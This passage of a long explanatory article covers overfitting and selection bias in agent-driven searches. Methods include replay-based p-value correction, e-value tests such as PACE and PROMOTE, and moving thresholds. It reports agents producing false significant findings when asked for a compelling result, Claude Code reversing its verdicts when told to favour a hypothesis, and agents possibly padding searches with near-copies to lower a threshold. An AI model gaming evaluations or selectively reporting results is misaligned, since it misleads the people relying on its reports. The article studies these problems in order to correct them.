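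Lin and colleagues then built a system that hides the questions and tests groups of changes separately before combining them. Across four benchmarks, the average gap fell from 5.0 to 3.1 points and the average held-out score rose by 3.4 points. Hiding the questions was only one of the system's new features, so we can't attribute the improvements to it alone.

### Why short strategies overfit less

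An agent that has fitted its work to particular validation examples must carry information about those examples in its final result. *What Fits* tests whether successful strategies contain much of this information. If a strategy depends on the validation data only through a description from a fixed list of M possible ones, then with probability 1 − δ its validation error differs from its true error by at most

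√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of validation examples. A short description has fewer possible versions, so M is smaller and the limit is tighter.

In the June 2026 experiments, a Claude agent searched for good models on eight datasets, for tasks ranging from classifying images to training a small language model. Another copy compressed the winning strategy into a very short prompt. A fresh copy then tried to reproduce the result using only that prompt and the training data, and largely succeeded with prompts of 32 tokens. The language-model strategy involved about 30 departures from the default settings, yet the fresh copy could still reproduce its result from a 16-token prompt and failed only at 8 tokens.

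*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also tested an agent that was told only whether each model it submitted had beaten the previous best. It found models at least as good as those from agents that saw full scores. With 50 submissions, 5,000 validation examples and at most seven improvements, the formula guarantees that the first model's measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7. With 200 examples, the margin for the seventh would be about 23 points, too wide to be useful for most plans.

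For the compressed prompts, the experiment is stronger evidence than the formula. A 32-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has so many possible versions that the formula guarantees a margin of only about 20 points, even with 5,000 examples. In the experiment, the researchers told agents to maximise the validation score by any means and gave them direct access to the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. These false gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. This check caught every overfitted checkpoint and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

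The short prompts work because both agents already know a great deal about machine learning, so a few tokens such as "Use the Muon optimizer" can replace pages of explanation. A company could check a customer-service plan in a similar way by giving a fresh agent a two-sentence summary of it and testing the plan that agent writes. If the original plan contains 40 special rules copied from test requests, the new plan should lose most of the original's advantage. A plan with many useful but unpredictable details, such as the company's real refund limits, would also fail this check, so a failed reproduction is a reason to run a fresh test, not proof of overfitting.

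### Registering a test for a model not yet released

Researchers can guard against selective reporting by preregistering a study, which means publishing the full analysis plan before they collect the data. This doesn't work well when a language model produces the data, because a researcher can try many prompts in private and then register the one that gave the desired answer. Such repeated attempts to get a significant result are called p-hacking.

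Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering a study to run on a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher uses current models to settle the prompts, settings and analysis, then registers them with a rule for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could skip a model that gave an unwelcome result.

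The test used two questions with known answers. The first asked what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The second asked whether people keeping a food diary ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which was true about half the time. The test covered 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. The hack failed on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

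Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the next eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok. When they limited the analysis to models from a single company, the failure rate was lower but still at least 50%, so a wider choice of eligible models gives more protection.

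Luck may explain much of the diary result. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. If every hack had succeeded only by luck, about 69% would fail on the next model, close to the observed 72.7%. Lucky results often fail to repeat, so this failure rate is weak evidence that deliberately biased prompts stop working on new models.

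Testing on a new model also doesn't replace testing on new data, because the reviews and diaries stayed the same and any peculiarity of that sample would affect both models. If an agent's plan fails on the next model, the original score may have been lucky, or the plan may have depended on how the old model behaved. Running the plan on new tasks with both models would separate the two explanations.

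### Trading strategies on new data

A trading strategy's failure after its backtest is similarly ambiguous. The original result may have been luck, or the market may have changed. McLean and Pontiff's study of published predictors, cited earlier, separates these causes by splitting the later data at the publication date, because few outsiders knew about a predictor before then. On average, a predictor that earned 10% a year in the original sample would earn about 7.4% between the end of that sample and publication, and about 4.2% afterwards.

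McLean and Pontiff treat the initial 26% drop as an upper limit on the effect of selection, since some traders may have discovered a predictor before its publication. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. That further drop was a real loss of value rather than inflation in the original score, and correcting the score for the number of trials could not have predicted it.

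*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) studied 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where the public could write and backtest strategies. Each algorithm had at least six months of later data. Its backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later ratios. Six months is too short a test for this result to show that the backtests were worthless. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect forecast of them would explain only 11% of the variation in the measured ratios.

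They also found that the more backtests a developer had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short. This points more directly to selection, because there is no obvious reason why a general change in the market would hurt the most heavily tested algorithms most.

Comparing the winner with an investment that nobody selected can also help separate the causes of a decline. In Gençay's search of American shares, the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 1.51 after the search years, while the ratio for holding all the shares equally fell by 0.55. The equal holding therefore matched about a third of the winner's decline. The rest could be due to selection inflating the winner's original ratio, the disappearance of a real pattern or ordinary noise, and nine years of data are too few to tell these apart.

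The comparison is easier for customer-service plans because the company can run its old plan on the same new requests as the winning plan. If both plans score lower than before, the new requests are probably harder, while a drop in the winning plan's score alone suggests that its original score was inflated.

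## Rerunning the agent to measure its selection

Sometimes the evaluator has only the data that the search used. Corrections based on the search's own results leave out the candidates that the agent would have written if its scores had been different. But an agent is a program, so the evaluator can restore its starting conditions, change the data and see what it chooses.

### Replaying the agent step by step

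Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, turned this idea into a correction for agents that analyse data. Such an agent receives a dataset and a question, tries several analyses and reports one of them with a p-value. The correction works like this:

1. Save the agent's final analysis as a program, and note its p-value on the full data.
2. Draw a random subsample of the data, without repeats, and run the saved program on it.
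3. Call the subsample favourable if the program's p-value is no higher than the original one.
4. Reset the agent and give it the subsample with the original prompt, so that it does the whole job again with no memory of the first run.
5. Ask the agent to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it settled on. Then show it the original statement and ask whether the two match.
6. Repeat this for many favourable and unfavourable subsamples, and record how often the agent chooses the original analysis in each group.

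White's Reality Check draws tasks with replacement, which is harmless when the candidates are fixed. But an agent rerun on such a sample might notice the duplicated rows and change its behaviour. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers adjusted the documentation for each subsample.

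The selection multiplier, λ, compares how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks favourable with how often it chooses it overall:

λ = P(chosen | p-value ≤ p) / P(chosen)

If there is no real effect, a valid test gives a p-value of p or lower with probability p. Bayes' rule then gives the corrected p-value:

P(p-value ≤ p | chosen) = P(p-value ≤ p) × P(chosen | p-value ≤ p) / P(chosen) = p × λ

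The left-hand side is the chance of a result at least this good among the cases where the agent would have reported this analysis.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02. In replays, it chooses the same analysis on 24.2% of favourable subsamples and 9.7% of the others. If there were no effect, 2% of datasets would be favourable, so the agent would choose this analysis about 10% of the time overall (0.02 × 24.2% + 0.98 × 9.7%). Dividing 24.2% by 10% gives a multiplier of 2.42, which raises the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.048. The multiplier would be 1 if the agent always reported the same analysis, and 50 if it chose the analysis only when p was 0.02 or lower, which would make the corrected p-value 1.

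Gunsilius and colleagues checked the calculation by giving an agent a menu of 108 analyses and telling it which of three selection rules to follow. The original p-value was 0.026 under all three rules.

| Rule the agent followed | Chosen when favourable | Chosen otherwise | Multiplier | Corrected p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report one named analysis | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
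| Report the most negative result | 16% | 12% | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named analysis if negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 99% | 5% | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The exact values come from applying each rule by computer to 20,000 subsamples. They confirm that a few hundred replays are enough to estimate the multiplier for subsamples, but the multiplier for the full data could differ.

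### False findings on data with no effects

For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset covered 2,000 people and nine outcomes, measured twice. The researchers asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and a discussion of how exploratory that finding was. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

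The false findings came from the agents choosing what to report after seeing the results, not from the programs they wrote. In a related experiment, GPT-6-Luna's saved programs gave false positives on only 4 to 6% of new datasets with no effect.

Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the replay correction to GPT-6-Luna. With 640 replays per dataset, the false positive rate on simulated data fell from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, with a fake treatment that could not have had any effect, it fell from 97% to 5.9%. The corrected rates reflect only five false positives in 99 datasets and six in 102, so the true rates could easily be a few points higher or lower. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, no replay chose the original analysis again. When this happens, the method gives no estimate and treats the finding as not significant, which helps to keep the false positive rate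 low.

The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment specified in advance. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%.

### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

Many of the agents corrected their p-values without being asked. On the data with no effects, three of the four models applied some correction to at least 96% of their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests. But they always returned the uncorrected p-value for the finding itself, and the corrected value appeared in the opening of only 7 to 25% of reports.

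Moving the corrected value to the top would not be enough, because the number of tests an agent counts depends on the data it sees. The researchers gave agents the data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants before and after a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and used Holm's procedure to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it repeated the task on subsamples, it counted between 6 and 194 tests.

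A valid list would have to include every analysis the agent might report on any dataset. The replays produced 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 would raise the p-value to 1. The replay correction gives a p-value of 0.053 because it penalises the finding only to the extent that the agent's choice depended on the result.

The difference can determine whether a finding remains statistically significant. In another experiment, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", with p = 0.0123. Multiplying this p-value by six gives 0.074. In replays, the agent chose this analysis on 15.8% of favourable subsamples and 6.4% of the others, so the multiplier was 2.42 and the corrected p-value was 0.030.

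### When the verdict moves and the estimates don't

A corrected p-value doesn't help a reader who relies on a conclusion that the numbers don't support. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, using the same question about immigration and welfare. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the data 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare.

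| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to find support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to find support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Neither agent's estimates moved by a statistically significant amount, but Claude Code's verdicts almost completely reversed. It seldom loosened a rule it had stated to do this. More often, it never stated what results would count as support. Twelve of the runs told to find support had no such rule, and at least ten of them concluded in favour of the hypothesis. Telling the agents only that they believed the hypothesis had little effect on either estimates or verdicts.

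The study covers one question and two agents, and only one agent changed its verdicts much. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the estimates would have missed that change. Before searching for a customer-service plan, the evaluator can write down what margin over the existing plan would justify switching, then apply that rule without relying on the agent's summary.

### SIREN repeats only the final choice

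SIREN, the method by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, repeats only the choice among the finished candidates, not the search that produced them. It uses one half of the unused test items to weight the candidates and the other half to score them. Each candidate's weight is proportional to e^(score/τ), so a smaller τ gives more of the weight to the top scorers. In the main experiments, SIREN averages the results of ten random splits.

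To calculate a confidence interval, SIREN gives the items random weights 2,000 times and measures how much the estimate varies. The calculation accounts for both ways an item can affect the estimate, through the candidates' weights and through their scores on the second half. It doesn't require running the language model again.

The result is the expected score of a candidate picked at random according to the weights. Suppose three plans truly succeed on 60%, 65% and 70% of tasks. With τ = 1, the setting in those experiments, SIREN's estimate would be about 65%, even if the company is going to use the 70% plan. That figure describes the rule for choosing a plan, not the value of the selected plan or of the best one.

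The experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, with 11 models and two prompt-tuning methods. On average, the plain winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the lottery's expected score, depending on the subject and tuning method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. Much of that gap arises because the two methods estimate different things. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the expected result of its own selection rule, the typical errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

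But that comparison understates the winner's curse because it treats each candidate's average on the observed items as its true value, so luck in those items doesn't count as error. A simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items avoids both problems, since every way of choosing has the same true value. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high, and its nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

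### Replaying a search for plans

Gunsilius and colleagues designed their method for p-values and did not test the following extension to plans. Suppose an agent has searched for a plan using 200 customer requests, and the winning plan scored 80%. No new requests are available.

1. Choose 100 of the 200 requests at random.
2. Reset the agent and have it run the whole search on those requests only.
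3. Test the new winner on the other 100 requests, and subtract this score from its selection score.
4. Repeat with 20 random splits and average the differences.

If the winners average 78% on the requests used to choose them and 68% on the others, a search with 100 requests inflates scores by about 10 points. The original search used twice as many requests, so if it tried a similar number of plans, its inflation should be 50% to 71% of that by the earlier formula, or about 5 to 7 points. The original winner's true success rate is therefore probably around 74%. This estimate remains uncertain even with many replays, because they all reuse the same 200 requests.

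This version measures the average inflation from the whole search, including any fitting of plans to particular requests. It doesn't require the agent to find the same plan twice, but it also doesn't show whether this winner was luckier than usual.

Evaluators can also resample a stored table of results, which takes less compute than rerunning the agent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* tested this with tables of about 100 prompts. It ran a real search with an evolutionary prompt optimizer, then drew random samples from the tables, using the same numbers of prompts and test items as the search. The resampled inflation matched that of the real search within a 90% prediction range on all three tasks. Resampling may be less accurate for an agent that learns more from its scores, so a few real reruns would be a useful check.

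### What replay requires

Rerunning an agent measures its selection only if the agent's behaviour is stable. An evaluator who reruns a newer version of the model is measuring a different agent. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents received pro- or anti-immigration personas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 usable runs produced a significant result that matched the persona. No runs did so with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

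Behaviour also varies between tasks. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually refused to lead with the most statistically compelling result and had a multiplier of 1.00, although it reported many false findings in the simulated trials. A multiplier therefore applies only to the analysis, agent, prompt and kind of data for which it was measured.

The method requires the agent's choice to depend on the results in the same way in subsamples as in the full data. Small subsamples, such as 10% of the data, retain little of the luck that led to the original choice. But they can also obscure a real pattern that influenced the choice, which could make the multiplier too low. More replays can't correct this. The method also requires independent units, such as separate customers or whole countries. It does not yet cover time series, so it can't correct a trading strategy's backtest.

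The evaluator must recognise the same analysis in different runs. Statistical models and null hypotheses are fairly easy to compare, and the researchers had a stronger model check the matches on the restaurant data. Customer-service plans are harder to compare because two runs will seldom produce the same text. If the evaluator counts any two plans based on the same idea as a match, the multiplier won't account for selection among versions of that idea. But an evaluator that requires identical plans may find no matches.

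For this method to work, nobody can steer the agent between runs based on its results. Suppose a manager reads the first plan, dislikes its score and asks for a version with larger refunds. Replaying only the final prompt would leave out the manager's part in the selection. To avoid this, the manager could write the rule down in advance ("if the score is below 70%, ask for larger refunds") and include it in every replay.

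Rerunning the agent can also take a lot of computation. The restaurant analysis took 3,000 replays, and in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved program took to run. Using a small pilot to decide how many replays each group needs cut the total by a factor of three to five. In the extension for plans, if each search tests 100 plans on 100 requests, 20 replays take 200,000 test runs. Testing the original winner on 300 new requests would take only 300 test runs, so replay makes sense mainly when new requests are unavailable or very expensive to collect.

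## Searches that check results as they go

Replaying an agent corrects a result after the search has ended. Many agents adopt a plan earlier, as soon as its results look good enough. A person watching the results may also stop the test at a favourable moment. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it gives even a single plan more chances to look good by luck.

### How repeated looks mislead

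Suppose a company tests a new customer-service plan that is exactly as good as its existing one. An analyst checks the results after every 20 requests, up to 200, and stops and declares the new plan better if a one-sided test gives a p-value below 5%. A single check at the end would give a false positive 5% of the time. Ten checks raise that chance to about 17%, because the new plan's measured lead rises and falls as results arrive and the analyst can stop when it happens to be high. If the test had no end, the lead would eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors, so an analyst who kept checking would eventually declare the new plan better.

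Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-improving agent inspects its own statistics in every round, which invalidates a test designed for a fixed sample size. An evaluator who knew the number of checks in advance could divide the 5% false-positive rate among them, but an open-ended search has no fixed number of checks.

### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

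An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it. It works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the new plan is better.

The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and ignores requests on which both plans succeed or both fail. If the new plan is no better than the old one, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining request. The gambler bets half of their current money on the new plan each time, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. These average to 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average if the plans are equally good. The gambler's money at any moment is the e-value.

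If the new plan is no better, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20, and let p be the chance of getting there. The game is fair and the gambler can't go into debt, so no rule for when to quit can produce an average profit, and the final money averages at most 1. The cases that reach 20 contribute at least 20p to that average, and the others contribute at least zero. Therefore 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 5%. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the analyst check after every request and stop at any time.

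This flexibility makes the test less sensitive. In the earlier comparison on 200 tasks, the new plan passed 26 tasks that the existing plan failed and failed 12 that it passed. A single test at the end gave a p-value of about 0.01. The gambler would finish with 1.5^26 × 0.5^12, or about 9, which is less than 20, although the money might have reached 20 along the way, depending on the order of the tasks. Even betting 37% each time, the best fixed size in hindsight, would have given a final amount of 14.

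### PACE: a bet on each prompt change

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses this bet to decide whether an agent should adopt a change to its own prompt. It runs the current and revised prompts on the same tasks and adopts the revision once the money reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, the agent keeps its current prompt.

Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The agents reused 40 tasks in every round, and Shawn used 120 other tasks to check whether each adopted change had helped. In one experiment on school mathematics, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large improvement. Agents that kept any change with a better score adopted about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42% did not help. Agents using PACE adopted only the real improvement.

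In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find, but the models' answers varied randomly. Under the keep-if-better rule, the agents adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100% of which did not help, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. With PACE, the agents adopted fewer than one change per run on average.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE in the first experiment, so the main benefit came from requiring reasonable evidence before making a change. By stopping early, PACE also used about 18% fewer test runs than the keep-if-better rule.

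PACE can miss smaller improvements. Hu and Tang note that a revision needs at least eight more wins than losses. If the revision and the current prompt give different results on eight of 40 tasks, the revision has to win all eight. The large planted improvement raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points, so it passed easily. When Shawn planted an improvement of about 18 points, agents using PACE gained 14 points on average, while the keep-if-better rule gained all 18 but also adopted some harmful changes.

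Hu and Tang also measured the average effect of a single decision on fresh tasks. With a 16-task test, PACE gained 0.02 points per decision and the keep-if-better rule lost 0.47. With a 128-task test, PACE gained 0.43 and keep-if-better gained 0.50. Compared with keep-if-better, PACE therefore helped most when the test was small, mainly because it adopted almost nothing.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately. An agent that tests 100 useless changes could adopt up to five of them on average. Limiting the error for the whole search requires a higher boundary for each candidate.

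### PROMOTE: one error budget for the whole search

Benhamou and colleagues set such boundaries in PROMOTE, the trading protocol whose fingerprints and permanent records appeared earlier. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the strategy, including its code and assumed trading costs, and record its fingerprint.
2. Give it a share π of a fixed error budget. The shares of all strategies ever registered can't add up to more than 1.
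3. Start its e-value at 1 and update it using only returns that arrive after registration.
4. Accept the strategy if its e-value reaches 1/(0.05 × π).
5. Start trading no earlier than the next session (trading day), so that the return that triggered acceptance doesn't count as profit.

If 24 strategies share the budget equally, each strategy's e-value has to reach 24/0.05, or 480. A worthless strategy has at most a 1 in 480 chance of ever reaching that threshold, so even if all 24 are worthless, the chance that any of them does is at most 24/480, or 5%. This holds even if the strategies are near-copies, or if an agent invents new ones after seeing how the earlier ones performed. Earlier results can influence which strategy the agent registers, but they don't count toward its e-value.

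The daily bet depends on the strategy's return after costs, divided by a scale fixed in advance and then limited to between −1 and 1. Nobody knows the best bet size beforehand, so PROMOTE splits the initial stake equally among five sizes, from 2.5% to 35% of the current balance.

Benhamou and colleagues tested PROMOTE on 24 calendar strategies, such as buying at the turn of the month. To create histories in which no strategy could work, they took real daily returns and randomly flipped their signs, using the same flip for every strategy on a given day. They generated 3,000 such histories of 2,868 sessions each. Ordinary tests repeated every day accepted at least one strategy in 94.5% of the histories, while PROMOTE did so in 0.0%. Even for a single strategy, the repeated tests gave a false positive in about 23% of histories.

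These histories were an easy test for PROMOTE because trading costs made the strategies slightly unprofitable. Using a boundary of 20 for every strategy, without dividing the budget, led to false acceptances in only 0.7% of the histories.

In a harder test with no trading costs, an agent watched 32 series of random gains and losses and registered up to 12 that had recently done well. Repeated ordinary tests accepted at least one series in 93% of 3,000 searches. A boundary of 20 for each series reduced this to 18.4%, and PROMOTE reduced it to 1.8%. Dividing the budget therefore matters when an agent keeps adding candidates.

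The researchers also gave one strategy a real advantage by adding a small daily return to the funds in the direction it traded. The table shows how often PROMOTE accepted this strategy and the median wait when it did.

| Added return per day | Strategy's added return per year, before costs | Accepted | Median wait (sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.8% | 0% | none accepted |
| 0.10% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 |
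| 0.15% | 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 |
| 0.20% | 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 |
| 0.30% | 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 |

A wait of 2,327 sessions is more than nine years, even though most investors would consider the advantage enormous. The main benefit of checking every day was an earlier decision. Daily checks accepted the 14.4% strategy only slightly more often than a single check at the end with the same boundary, which accepted it in 67.1% of histories.

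On real market data from January 2015 to May 2026, PROMOTE accepted none of the 24 strategies. The highest e-value was 1.93, far below 480. There was probably little to find, because only two strategies had positive average returns after costs, and the better one earned less than 0.1% a year. Repeated ordinary tests would have accepted a January trading rule in 2016, although it lost 0.9% a year over the full period.

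An accepted strategy may no longer work. The 5% limit covers only strategies that have had no advantage at any time since registration. If a strategy works for five years and then stops, its accumulated winnings may carry it over the boundary later. To check whether it still works, the evaluator has to start a new e-value at 1 and give it another share of the budget.

### A threshold that moves with the search

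Few people can wait nine years for each decision. In a follow-up to his earlier experiments, Gençay instead had his trading system test every candidate on the same past data. After each trial, the system recalculates the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold from the trials so far. A new strategy replaces the current best only if its Sharpe ratio exceeds both the threshold and the current best's ratio. When the search ends, the system checks the winner again and reports no discovery if its Sharpe ratio is below the final threshold.

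The agent's own trials now affect the threshold, and adding mediocre candidates can lower it. The threshold is √V × κ, where V is the variance of the scores so far and κ is the expected maximum for N trials. Suppose the next candidate scores exactly the average of the first N:

- The sum of squared deviations from the average stays the same, but the variance formula now divides it by N instead of N − 1. The standard deviation √V therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N).
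- κ grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so one more trial raises it by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N).

The two effects combine to give

relative change in threshold ≈ −1/(2N) + 1/(2N ln N)

With 100 trials, adding one average candidate lowers the standard deviation by 0.5% and raises κ by about 0.1%, so the threshold falls by about 0.4%. Any candidate that scores less than about 0.9 standard deviations from the average also lowers the threshold. One such trial has little effect, but an agent can add many. Adding thirty average candidates after the first thirty would lower the threshold by about 20%, and a strategy that had previously failed might then pass.

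Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a minimum variance, which he set at 0.12 based on earlier searches. With 100 trials, this keeps the threshold from falling below √0.12 × 2.53, or an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.88. The second is a threshold that can rise but never fall. An agent then can't benefit from lowering the threshold, but it still has a weaker incentive to avoid unusual ideas. Once it has a good candidate, an extreme new score could permanently raise the threshold and disqualify that candidate, while another mediocre score would do no harm.

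To test the defences, he inserted 30 near-average candidates into each of 12 recorded sequences of trials. The unprotected threshold fell by a median of 0.18, the one with a minimum variance fell by 0.05, and the third version never fell. After the insertion, a strategy passed in four sequences with the unprotected threshold and in one with either defence.

There is only weak evidence that models exploit this weakness on their own. When GPT-4.1 saw a threshold that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones. The figure was 65% when it couldn't see the threshold and 64% when it saw one that never fell. This is the pattern Gençay predicted, but each figure comes from only three searches.

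### What the searches reported

Of Gençay's 53 searches, all 16 without a threshold reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with a threshold reported no discovery. The one strategy that passed the threshold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

The threshold didn't help the agents find better strategies, but it usually stopped them from reporting unproven ones. It may also have blocked some useful strategies. In exploratory searches that also used companies' accounts, some rejected strategies had Sharpe ratios as high as 0.77 on later data, but four years of data isn't enough to show whether they really worked.

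The threshold can also determine when a search stops. Under one rule, the search ended once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. In three searches with this rule, GPT-4.1 stopped after 8 or 9 trials, about a twelfth of the usual number, at a cost of about $0.10 instead of $1.80. Their later results were not clearly different from those of full searches. But when Gençay applied the rule to recordings of full searches, it stopped each one after at most 16 new candidates. A search that needed 50 attempts to find a good strategy would have ended too soon. The saving is therefore worthwhile only if good strategies are very rare or tend to appear early.

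### What each method guarantees

PROMOTE limits the chance of ever accepting a worthless strategy to 5%, as long as the evaluator follows the protocol and the strategies have no access to future data. Gençay's threshold has no such guarantee, and a search with more varied candidates than his could produce many more false discoveries under the same rule.

The moving threshold needs no new data, so it is useful for choosing which candidates to test further. An evaluator could then use PROMOTE for the few that pass, or test them once on a period kept out of the search. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading system that takes the second approach. Before opening the data for the final period, the system records that the period has been used, so even a crash doesn't allow another attempt. A language model proposed an option-selling rule with Sharpe ratios of 2.94 and 3.34 in the first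 two periods. In the final period the ratio was 0.26, and the system rejected the rule.

### Agents tested on a fixed set of tasks

Many agents have no stream of new results and are tested repeatedly on the same tasks. An evaluator can use a moving threshold for these agents, but like any threshold based on the observed spread, it can be too high when the plans really differ in quality.

E-values have a different problem. The bet is fair only if a plan that is no better has at most an even chance of winning each task where the results differ. An agent that has seen its failures on those tasks may write a plan that fixes them, and so wins most of the bets, without doing better on other requests. Hu and Tang note that reusing tasks in this way voids PACE's guarantee, as does picking the best of several revisions before the test. Shawn acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover the effects of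 reuse over a whole run.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, offer a partial solution. Their system freezes each candidate and then draws tasks at random from a fixed pool, putting each one back before the next draw. This makes the bet fair again, even for tasks the agent has already seen, but the bet concerns only the plan's average score on that pool. A plan that had memorised the answers to all 40 tasks in a pool would rightly pass, because it is better on those 40 tasks, though it might be no better on any others.

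The system also spreads the 5% over all attempts, without knowing how many there will be. In one version, attempt k gets 0.05/(k(k + 1)), so the e-value has to reach 40 on the first attempt, 120 on the second and 2,200 on the tenth. An agent that tries its weakest ideas first therefore makes it harder for the good ones to pass.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces TRUST, a method that makes the bet less favourable when a task is likely to have been used before. TRUST limits the expected share of harmful changes among those the agent adopts, which is a more lenient aim than limiting the chance of adopting even one. In tests with two models on three sets of tasks, 2.8% of the changes adopted under TRUST made the agent worse, compared with 45.6% under the keep-if-better rule. TRUST also had the highest average final gain, 24.8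 points. But its guarantee requires the evaluator to assume an upper limit on how much reuse inflates the scores, and it doesn't hold if that limit is too low.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) considers systems that keep generating and checking drafts until one seems good enough. The checker's scores are not valid e-values or p-values, so they cannot be used directly as bets. The method first compares them with a reference pool to obtain p-values.

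A company with a steady supply of new customer requests can avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that a new plan succeeds and the old one fails on 13% of requests, while the reverse happens on 6%. With a well-chosen bet size, the new plan's e-value would typically reach 20 after about 230 new requests. If 100 plans shared the error budget equally, the boundary would rise to 2,000, but the plan would need only about 580 requests because the money compounds. Many companies receive that many requests in a day, so the delay that makes PROMOTE impractical for most trading strategies would hardly matter.

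## Errors that corrections for selection do not remove

The methods described so far deal with random error, which averages out over enough measurements, but systematic error, such as the judge's consistent bias in the earlier example, doesn't average out. Suppose a company's software counts a request as resolved if the customer doesn't write back, and one customer in ten gives up without getting help. A plan that actually resolves 67% of requests will then score about 77%, and testing it on more requests will only bring the score closer to 77%.

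Correcting for the number of trials doesn't remove the extra 10 points, and neither does a held-out test that uses the same software. If the error is the same for every plan, the company can still choose the right one. But the error is larger for frustrating plans, because they make more customers give up, so a search among many plans will tend to favour them.

### Leakage

Leakage is one source of systematic error. It occurs when a candidate has information in testing that it would not have in real use. For example, the record of a past request may include a satisfaction rating that the customer gave after the case closed. A plan that offers refunds only to customers with low ratings would do well in testing, but new requests have no ratings yet.

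Statistical corrections can't catch leakage, as the strategy that Gençay planted in his experiments shows. The strategy used each share's return for the next day, and in the design years, 2017–2021, it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. With the spread of scores in his main search, the threshold would reach 34.7 only if the number of trials had more than a thousand digits. The held-out years did not reveal the leakage either, because the strategy had the next day's returns for those years too. Its Sharpe ratio in those years was 51.5.

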